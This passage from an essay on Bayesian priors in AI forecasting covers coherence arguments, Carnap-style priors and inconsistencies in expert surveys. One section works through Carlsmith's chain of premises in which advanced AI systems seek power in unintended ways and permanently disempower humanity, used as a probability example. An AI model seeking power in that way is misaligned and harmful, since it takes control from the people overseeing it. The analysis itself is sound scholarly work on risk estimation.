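# What Rationality Requires of Prior Probabilities in AI Forecasting

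## Credences, priors and why forecasts about AI lean on them

A prior probability, or prior, is how strongly a person believes a claim before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The term comes from Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy concerned with how strongly people should believe things and how that should change as they learn. The field is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763.

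Forecasts about artificial intelligence depend on priors to an unusual degree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey that asked AI experts, among others, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. No AI catastrophe on that scale has ever happened, so the experts couldn't base these figures on how often such catastrophes occur. Each had to start from some prior probability and adjust it for whatever seemed relevant, and two experts who adjust in the same way will still disagree if they start from different priors.

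### Coherence and learning

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Bayesians hold that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states as three axioms:

- Non-negativity: no credence is below 0.
- Normalization: the credence that some possibility or other is the true one equals 1.
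- Additivity: if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Credences that obey the probability axioms are called coherent. Bayesians defend coherence mainly by arguing that a person with incoherent credences would accept bets that together guarantee a loss, or that some other set of credences would be more accurate than hers however things turned out.

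People also have credences on a supposition, as the experts did when they answered separately for slow and for rapid progress. The conditional credence in A given B is the credence in both together divided by the credence in B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another survey of the same panel, this one about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of agreement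 by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Medians from a crowd can be inconsistent with one another, so this example uses one forecaster who holds all four as her own estimates. Her credence in AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The same multiplication gives 0.2 each for 2040 to 2050, 2051 to 2065, and the rest of the century. The remaining 0.2 is her credence that AGI will not arrive before 2100. These five possibilities are mutually exclusive, and their credences sum to 1.

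If 2040 arrives without AGI, she should update by conditionalization, the rule that her new credences should equal her old credences conditional on what she has learned. She sets her credence in AGI by 2040 to zero and scales up the other four credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Each rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Her credence in AGI before 2100 drops from 80% to 75%, and her credence in AGI by 2050 drops from 40% to 25%. The ratios among the remaining four stay the same because all four possibilities fit the evidence equally well. How likely she thinks 2045 is relative to 2060 therefore still comes from her prior.

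### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most evidence does not rule anything out. It is merely more probable if one hypothesis is true than if another is, and for such cases there is a handier version of the same rule. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. The definition of conditional credence yields Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same formula holds for the hypothesis that H is false. Divide the first by the second and P(E) cancels:

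P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The left side is the posterior odds on H, meaning the odds after the evidence. They equal the prior odds (the first bracket) multiplied by the likelihood ratio (the second), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. A credence of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and a credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

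Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and a pessimist gives it 30%. A laboratory then reports an alarming result, and both agree that this result is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. The table shows their updated probabilities, and what those would be if the likelihood ratio were 100.

| Evidence | Sceptic's odds | Sceptic's credence | Pessimist's odds | Pessimist's credence | Pessimist's odds ÷ sceptic's odds |
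|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% | 3 to 7 | 30% | 42 |
| Likelihood ratio 3 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 9 to 7 | 56% | 42 |
| Likelihood ratio 100 | 100 to 99 | 50% | 300 to 7 | 98% | 42 |

The ratio between the two forecasters' odds, shown in the last column, stays at about 42 however much evidence arrives, because both multiply their odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 29 to 53 after the weaker evidence, even though both forecasters read that evidence identically and both became more worried. Only very strong evidence closes the gap. The sceptic needs a likelihood ratio of 42 just to reach the pessimist's starting probability. Two successive results with a ratio of 100 each would put the sceptic at 99.0% and the pessimist at 99.98%, which for most purposes would end the disagreement.

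Real disagreements can be wider than this one. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes sceptical and concerned forecasters who finished eight weeks of discussion at 0.12% and 20% respectively, which puts their odds about 208 times apart.

All of this assumes that people agree on the likelihood ratios, and they may not. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on an internet forum, describes a hypothetical new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws. One observer concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than control, while another sees a warning that will prompt governments to act in time. If the pessimist doubles his odds on such news and the sceptic halves hers, their probabilities move to 46% and 0.5%, and the ratio between their odds rises from 42 to about 170.

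### Three things people call a prior

The word "prior" covers at least three different things, and an argument about AI risk can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

The most ambitious kind of prior is a starting point that comes before all evidence. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, calls it an ur-prior and finds several accounts of it in the literature: the credences a person should have with no evidence, the credences she actually began with, or the standards by which she judges what evidence supports. A person with an ur-prior can work out what to believe today by conditioning it on everything she has learned so far. One attraction of this method is that someone who updated wrongly last year can go back to the ur-prior and recalculate, whereas ordinary step-by-step updating would carry the error forward.

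In the more modest, everyday Bayesian sense, a prior is the credence someone holds just before taking account of a particular piece of evidence. It may already reflect a lot of earlier evidence, since the posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability that various systems are conscious, uses the word this way. Every system starts with a prior of 1/6 before the researchers count any of its observed traits, and they then vary that figure to see how much the results depend on it.

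A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. It is a fact about those cases, not a belief, and it becomes a forecaster's prior when they decide that the new case belongs with the old ones. The prior can depend heavily on that decision. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reports that different reference classes "generate priors" for human extinction from AGI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

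AI forecasters usually use "prior" in the everyday Bayesian sense and set their priors using base rates. For example, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since heard only how much labour and computing power the field used each year and that AGI has not arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson's central estimate is that in 2021 this person should have given AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%, and he offers the estimate as a prior to revise with further evidence.

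This is not an ur-prior, because it already accounts for more than sixty years of failure to build AGI. A forecaster who started from the 8% and then lowered it because AGI had not appeared by 2020 would count those failures twice.

### Why the starting point weighs so much

Under the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a prior matters less when likelihood ratios are further from 1 and when such evidence arrives more often. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on priors because the evidence tends to have likelihood ratios close to 1, and stronger evidence seldom arrives.

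Forecasting an AI catastrophe is hard partly because it has no precedent. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but astronomers can track orbits, and each new observation bears directly on whether a given asteroid will hit. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues, by contrast, that we have no comparably informative data on AI. Another year without disaster is expected both if AI is safe and if disaster lies further ahead, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the posterior odds depend mostly on the prior odds.

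This goes too far as a claim about every pessimistic view. Suppose someone thought that each year carried a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors to record it. Each quiet year would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 relative to the view that the risk is negligible, and twenty quiet years would have a combined ratio of about 0.36. Those years would be evidence against the 5% estimate, though the evidence builds up slowly. The argument does hold against anyone who expects the danger to come from systems much more capable than today's, because that view also predicts quiet years before such systems exist.

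The evidence that does arrive tends to be indirect. When a coin is known to have a 0.6 chance of heads, everyone will agree how probable a head is. No comparable theory fixes how probable a worrying laboratory result would be in a world headed for catastrophe, so the forecaster has to supply that number too. She needs this conditional credence, called the likelihood, before the result comes in, so her starting assumptions affect both the prior and the likelihood it is multiplied by.

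Some outcomes also come too late to check a forecast against, or can't be used to check it at all. Most people now making forecasts for 2100 will have ended their careers by then. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because any forecaster still alive will find that extinction has not happened, whatever the risk was. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says it would be irrational to offer to buy a bet on the destruction of all human life within ten years, however strongly one believed it would happen. The winner would not be alive to collect. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which is strongly critical of such forecasts, grants that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late".

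Even so, these numbers are unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers who feared disaster also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when doing nothing is itself one of the options, decision-makers must rely on rough probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgement. This seems right, and it is a reason to use such probabilities, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 30%.

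Short-run questions about what AI can do are a different world. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI agent's predicted success rate falls to some set level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026 on which it added results for new models, or roughly one a month. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would manage with 80% success by the end of that year. The record stood at an hour and a half, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone whose prior had centred on two hours found out almost at once. (The supply of data has its own limits: METR warned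 in the same update that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.)

Quick feedback of this kind has not so far settled the long-run forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the date it did so. Domain experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports both misses and that participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

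### Consistency and content

The sceptic and the pessimist both have credences that obey the probability axioms, and both conditionalize correctly. If one of them is unreasonable, the fault must lie in the content of that person's prior.

Consistency alone does not settle what to believe, even about ordinary subjects. After seeing a hundred black ravens, most people grow more confident that the next will be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that coherence and conditionalization do not require this, since a person's credence could rise or fall depending on which coherent prior she started with. So the expectation that the future will resemble the past, on which every base rate relies, must come from something other than the axioms.

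Bayesians disagree about whether rationality constrains only how credences fit together or also which credences a person may start with. Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians think a rational prior must also meet further standards, above all freedom from bias, which they commonly take to mean spreading credence evenly across possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another.

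The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A subjective Bayesian may allow any credence that the first ball drawn will be black. An objective Bayesian insists on 1/2, because swapping the words "red" and "black" should not change the answer of someone who knows nothing about the balls. It is much less clear what could be swapped in the case of an AI catastrophe. Objective Bayesians also do not claim that their principles settle a unique prior for every question.

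## What coherence requires and what it leaves open

Subjective and objective Bayesians both require coherence, and they defend it with two main arguments, one about betting and one about accuracy. Neither argument helps a forecaster choose between a prior of 1% and one of 30%.

### The betting argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, even though the person who takes the bets finds each one acceptable by itself. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti took it up in 1937. The argument runs roughly as follows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*:

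1. A person with credence q in a claim should be willing to pay $100 × q for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. She should be equally willing to sell the bet at that price.
2. If her credences break the laws of probability, someone can choose bets at her own prices that guarantee her a loss. (This is a mathematical theorem.)
3. Her credences should not expose her to a guaranteed loss.
4. Her credences should therefore obey the laws of probability.

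Let A be the claim that AGI will arrive before 2050, and suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. These credences add up to 1.05, but they should add up to 1. By the first premise, she will buy both of the bets below.

| Bet | Price | Result if A is true | Result if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if A | $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| $100 if not-A | $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Both bets | $105 | −$5 | −$5 |

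Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she spends $105 to get $100 back. If her credences had been 0.60 and 0.30, a bookmaker would have bought both bets from her for $90 and collected $100.

The threat of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent only if coherent people can avoid it. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

The obvious objection is that nobody has to bet. A forecaster who hates gambling can be very confident of A and still turn down every bet on it, and few people meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that if the forecaster sold the two bets at her prices, she would make $5 whatever happened, so one could equally argue that people ought to be incoherent. His remedy is to have people accept bets that are better than fair as well as those that are exactly fair. Coherent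 people can then make sure gains too, whenever someone offers them bets cheaply enough, so incoherence no longer has a special advantage.

Defenders of the argument also reply that the lost money only illustrates a fault in how she values things, which she would still have if she refused to bet. The two bets together guarantee $100, yet she values them at $105 when they are offered separately. Ramsey thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on how the same options are presented.

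The reply still assumes that two bets are worth the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus, so he might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth. Someone who is only 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard that it was proved therefore counts as incoherent, though she seems to be reasoning well from what she knows. The argument is strongest for someone who uses her credences to make decisions and measures the stakes in units that add up, which is roughly how a planner would use a forecast of AI risk.

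### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument for coherence that does not involve money, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it. The argument treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The most popular measure of the error in these estimates is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the sum of the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth values.

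Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, her errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the errors swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She can therefore work out, without any evidence about A, that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate.

The forecaster with 0.75 and 0.30 is in the same position. If she lowers each credence by 0.025, her error falls from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if A is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if A is false. A graph with credence in A on one axis and credence in not-A on the other shows why. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the truth is at one end of that line. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings a forecaster closer to both ends.

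The result holds for many other measures of error. Such a measure, or scoring rule, is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to score better than any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a theorem for all continuous, strictly proper scoring rules. It shows that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out, and that no coherent set has such an alternative.

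The advantage of coherent credences depends on how we measure error. If we add up the plain errors without squaring them, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation score 1.0 whether or not the claim is true, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Joyce replied in 2009 that measures which are not strictly proper cannot be right. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim expects a plain error of 0.42 if she keeps that credence, but only 0.30 if she switches to 1. On this measure, 0.7 could never be the only rational response to any evidence, yet it surely is the only rational credence in heads for someone who knows only that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads.

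This reply gives coherent credences a guarantee that incoherent ones lack. A critic who doubts that credences should be probabilities may object that this favors coherent credences from the start. The reply should still persuade anyone who agrees that known chances ought to fix credences.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different worry. Suppose someone knows that the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, but has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is sure to beat hers on the Brier score changes the 0.7, which already matches the known chance. The sensible repair is to lower her credence in tails to 0.3, because a 0.7 chance of heads implies a 0.3 chance of tails. But if the coin then lands tails, this repair worsens her Brier score from 0.65 to 0.98. The accuracy argument shows that her credences are flawed, but she needs her evidence about the coin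 to know which one to change.

### What Savage's theorem adds

The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences among actions. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one of which is that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. Savage proved that she then chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by some probability distribution. His theorem improves on arguments about betting for money because it also derives a scale of value from her preferences. DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the theorem does not show that the distribution describes what she believes. It also does not favour one distribution over another, so two people can satisfy the axioms while one chooses as if AI catastrophe had a 1% chance and the other as if it had a 30%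 chance.

### Two coherent priors

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed how much coherence leaves open by comparing priors over repeated trials. Suppose an evaluator will run a safety test on three successive AI models, each of which will pass (P) or fail (F), so that eight sequences of results are possible.

One possible prior, the sequence prior, gives each of the eight sequences a credence of 1/8. Another, the frequency prior, gives each possible number of passes (0, 1, 2 or 3) a credence of 1/4 and divides that credence equally among the sequences with that many passes.

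| Passes | Possible sequences | Credence in each: sequence prior | Credence in each: frequency prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | PPP | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | PPF, PFP, FPP | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | PFF, FPF, FFP | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Before any tests, both priors give the third model a 1/2 chance of passing. Suppose the first two models pass, which leaves only PPP and PPF. Under the sequence prior, these are still equally likely, so the credence that the third model will pass stays at 1/2. Under the frequency prior, PPP is three times as likely as PPF, so the credence rises to 3/4.

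The difference grows with more trials. After a hundred passes in a row, a person who began with the frequency prior gives the next model a 101/102 chance of passing, in line with Laplace's rule. A person who began with the sequence prior still says 1/2. If she applied the same prior to years with and without an AI catastrophe, she would put next year's risk at 50% no matter how many years had passed without one.

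Both priors are coherent. In each column, no credence is negative, the eight credences add up to 1, and the credence in any broader claim, such as "at least two models pass", is the sum of the credences in the sequences that make it true. By Kemeny and Lehman's theorem, no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against either person, and by the accuracy theorem, neither could switch to credences that are sure to be more accurate. Both people also update by conditionalization. Coherence requires only that a person's credences fit one another, and hers do, however little she learns from the results.

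The sequence prior is sometimes even the right one. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should give every sequence of a given number of tosses the same credence, and should not expect heads more after a run of heads. A coherent prior can also lead a person to expect an outcome less each time she sees it, as with the black ravens. If she draws balls without replacement from an urn that she knows holds five black and five white, her credence that the next ball will be black should fall from 1/2 to 4/9 after she draws one black ball.

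### Would regularity help?

Some Bayesians want to add a requirement called regularity: no claim that could be true should get a credence of 0. It follows that no claim that could be false should get a credence of 1. Regularity is appealing because evidence can't change a credence of 0. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, someone who starts with odds of zero on AI catastrophe will still have odds of zero after multiplying by any likelihood ratio.

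A betting argument also supports regularity, though it is weaker. A person with a credence of 0 in catastrophe should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay $100 if catastrophe happens. She cannot gain from this and might lose. Kemeny and Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that anyone who violates regularity is open to bets of this sort. Being open to them is less clearly irrational than being open to a sure loss.

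Regularity conflicts with ordinary conditionalization. If a forecaster reaches 2040 without AGI and conditionalizes on that fact, her credence in AGI by that date falls to exactly 0, which regularity forbids. Defenders of regularity can instead adopt Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule under which evidence need not make anything certain.

Cases with infinitely many possibilities cause more trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias. Her credence that the bias lies in any given interval equals the interval's length, so her credence that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2. The claim that the coin is exactly fair corresponds to an interval of length zero, so she gives it a credence of 0, even though it might be true. Yet her credences seem coherent. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that she should give the claim an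 infinitesimal credence, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Others would drop regularity and require only that she regard the coin's being fair as more probable than a contradiction.

Even without these difficulties, regularity would do little to narrow the choice of priors. It rules out a credence of 0 in AI catastrophe but allows a credence of one in a billion billion. It also allows the sequence prior, which gives every sequence of results some positive credence, even though a person with that prior never learns from what she observes.

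### Probability as a logic

Subjective Bayesians can answer that none of this is a defect. De Finetti held that any coherent prior is permissible, and the philosopher Colin Howson defended this position by comparing probability to deductive logic. Deductive logic determines what follows from premises, and nobody faults it for not supplying them. In Howson's view, probability does the same for degrees of belief, with priors as the premises and posteriors as the conclusions.

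This is also how Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, responds to David Hume's argument that past success gives no reason to expect future success. Howson thinks Hume was right that observations alone never support a prediction, so a sound inductive argument needs at least one further assumption that gives more weight to some of the possibilities consistent with the data. The frequency prior is one such assumption. Howson argues that there is a logic that makes inductive reasoning "sound given suitable premisses, but does not justify those premisses".

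Howson (2013), in *Hume’s theorem*, denies that the missing justification can be found in de Finetti's work on exchangeability, the judgement that the order in which results arrive makes no difference to their probability. The two priors above give one reason to agree with him. Under both, PPF, PFP and FPP are equally probable, so both are exchangeable, but only a person with the frequency prior learns from the results.

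Howson's view gives up on a theory of inductive support. John Maynard Keynes had hoped that probability would measure how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, just as deductive logic determines whether premises entail one. Ramsey replied that he could find no such relations between evidence and conclusions. If he was right, we can't say how strongly twenty quiet years support the view that AI is safe until someone supplies a prior. Critics think the comparison with deduction counts against stopping at coherence, because philosophers have built substantive theories of inductive inference on top of deductive logic and could be expected to do the same with coherence.

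de Canson, in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem*, attacks the view from within. Howson needs conditionalization to be a sound rule of inference whatever priors a person feeds into it, and de Canson argues that nobody can justify the rule without also justifying the priors. The sequence prior gives the worry some force. After a hundred passes, conditionalization tells a person who began with that prior to stay at 1/2. If she had no good reason for her starting point, it is hard to see what reason she has to stick to it now.

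Howson's view of what the laws of probability can do by themselves is well supported, but it doesn't follow that one coherent prior is as reasonable as any other. "The moon is made of cheese" is a logically consistent premise, yet astronomy gives us good reason to reject it. In *Logic with numbers*, Howson himself presents probability as a logic rather than a theory of rationality, which leaves room for standards from elsewhere.

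### Choosing a prior by its performance

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that one cannot skip the philosophy and use whichever prior works best without already relying on a prior.

For example, suppose two models have passed their safety tests. A person with one of the two priors then forecasts a 1/2 chance that the third model will pass, and a person with the other forecasts 3/4. The table gives the squared error that each person should expect from each forecast.

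| Who is judging | Expected error of forecasting 1/2 | Expected error of forecasting 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who began with the sequence prior | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Person who began with the frequency prior | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Each forecaster expects her own forecast to score better, as she must under any strictly proper scoring rule. DiGiovanni raises a similar objection to the claim that some beliefs lead to "better decisions", when "better" means higher expected utility according to those same beliefs. Testing the priors on a set of invented problems doesn't help either, because someone has to decide which problems resemble the real ones.

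Actual results need not settle the disagreement. If ninety of the first hundred models passed, the person who began with the frequency prior would have made much better forecasts. Her rival could accept this and still see no reason to expect it to continue, because on the rival's own prior the next test is as unpredictable as ever. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that people need some reason to think that whatever produced past success is still at work before they treat that success as a guide. They suggest, for instance, that gut feeling is a decent guide to other people's character but a poor guide to the stock market, and what we know of psychology helps to explain the difference. If the only support for believing that the source of past success is still at work is that beliefs formed in the same way have done well before, people are again relying on past success without a reason to think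 it will continue.

Some methods have been proven to approach the best achievable results in the long run. These proofs assume that the user can try things many times and see how they turn out. Nobody has yet observed whether a safety measure prevented a catastrophe from advanced AI, so researchers have only indirect evidence, and some mistakes would leave no chance to try again.

Track records are still useful. Almost everyone already expects the future to resemble the past in many respects, and people who share that expectation can learn a good deal from who has forecast well, but they cannot use the record to justify the expectation itself. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the choice of a prior has to rest partly on principles that people accept for other reasons, such as the principle of indifference or Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. They note, citing the writer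 Eliezer Yudkowsky, that even Occam's razor cannot be justified by its own past success. The hypothesis that the razor has worked until today and will fail from tomorrow fits the record equally well, and the usual reason for dismissing that hypothesis is that it is more complicated, which already assumes the razor.

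## Inconsistencies that coherence exposes in AI forecasts

Coherence leaves the choice of a prior open, but anyone can use it to check whether a set of forecasts is consistent, and some of the best-known forecasts about AI fail that check.

### Surveys that ask about one event in two ways

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked one random subset when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller subset when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

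An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task should also be able to take over every occupation. Anyone who accepts this must think that full automation of occupations by a given year is at least as probable as full automation of tasks by that year, so their 50% date for occupations can't be later than their 50% date for tasks. In the survey, the 50% date for occupations was 69 years later. It was also more than sixty years later in the earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022.

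This doesn't show that any single researcher was inconsistent, since each participant saw only some of the questions. But the survey assigned questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that has appeared three times. Differences in wording may explain part of it. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

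The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the participants received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would be reached. The other half received fixed dates and gave probabilities. Both formats elicit points on the same curve, but for the task question the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. A 50% chance of arrival within 17 years implies at least a 50% chance within 20 years, yet the second group's average curve was still below 50% at 20 years. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the published date of 2047 depends on that decision.

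Some individuals did contradict themselves. A milestone that arrives by 2033 has also arrived by 2043, so the probability for 2043 cannot be lower than the probability for 2033. But 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, and Grace and colleagues discarded those answers as errors. Seven of the 196 gave answers that added up to 100% across the dates, probably because they had misread the question as asking them to divide 100% among the dates.

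Forecasts of extinction show a similar problem. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different subset gave a median of 10% when asked about the chance that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be noise or people's tendency to find more specific stories more convincing. In the 2023 survey, much larger groups answered the same two questions and gave the same two medians, which makes noise a weaker explanation. Their means were closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%.

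A later survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), gave a more mixed result. In May 2024, 582 AI researchers were asked when an AI system would have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Their median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two question formats (p = 0.882). The answers for the end of the century still look inconsistent. Researchers given fixed dates gave a median probability of 70% by 2100, but among those given fixed probabilities, the median date for a 90% chance was also 2100. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the fixed-probability format did not let people answer "never". Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that no AI will ever have experiences cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, so any year she enters will misstate her view.

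These comparisons don't determine which answer a researcher should keep. If she has given 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, she could make the second date earlier, make the first one later, or decide that she had different events in mind, and she has to think about machines and jobs to choose among these options.

### Multiplying a chain of premises

A forecaster can also break a large claim into parts and work out what they imply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans based on a realistic understanding of how power would help them. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence assuming all the earlier ones were true.

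| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 0.40 | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very large damage, say over $1 trillion | 0.65 | 14% |
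| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Multiplying these conditional credences gives the credence that all six premises are true, so anyone who accepts the six figures is committed to about 5%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. If he still accepted the argument's structure, at least one of its six probabilities had to rise. He could have reached 10% by raising only the third, from 0.40 to 0.78, or by raising each of the first five by about a seventh. When he put in low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

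Critics of this kind of estimate warn of a multiple-stage fallacy, in which anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. People hesitate to give any stage a credence close to 1, and multiplying these credences produces a low total. Ten stages at 80% each leave only 11%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they judge a later one. A forecaster judging the fifth premise should imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and her sense of what is likely today may be a poor guide to that world.

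Splitting a claim does not lower its probability if the forecaster gets the conditional credences right. Suppose she divides a stage with a credence of 0.40 into two smaller steps. Her credence in the first step and her credence in the second given the first must multiply to 0.40, so each could be about 0.63. If she gives each 0.50 because she feels unsure about both, she has lowered the stage to 0.25 without learning anything. Her two credences in the stage are now incompatible, and she may decide on reflection that 0.25 is the right one, because a single stage can hide several things that all have to happen. The answers about extinction suggest that people sometimes find a detailed story too believable when they judge it as a whole.

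Carlsmith rewrote his argument to try to guard against the problem. One version has only three premises: that the systems are feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). He also restated both versions as lists of ways the catastrophe might fail to happen. Each time he got about 5%. This gives some reassurance that the number of stages didn't determine the result, but not much, because he already knew the total he was checking against.

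The two versions are slightly inconsistent. The shorter one drops the premise about strong incentives, so every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, and the three should be at least as probable together. But their probabilities multiply to 4.6%, against 5.1% for the six. The difference is small given how rough the figures are, and raising the 20% to 23% or lowering one of the original six probabilities would remove it.

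### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

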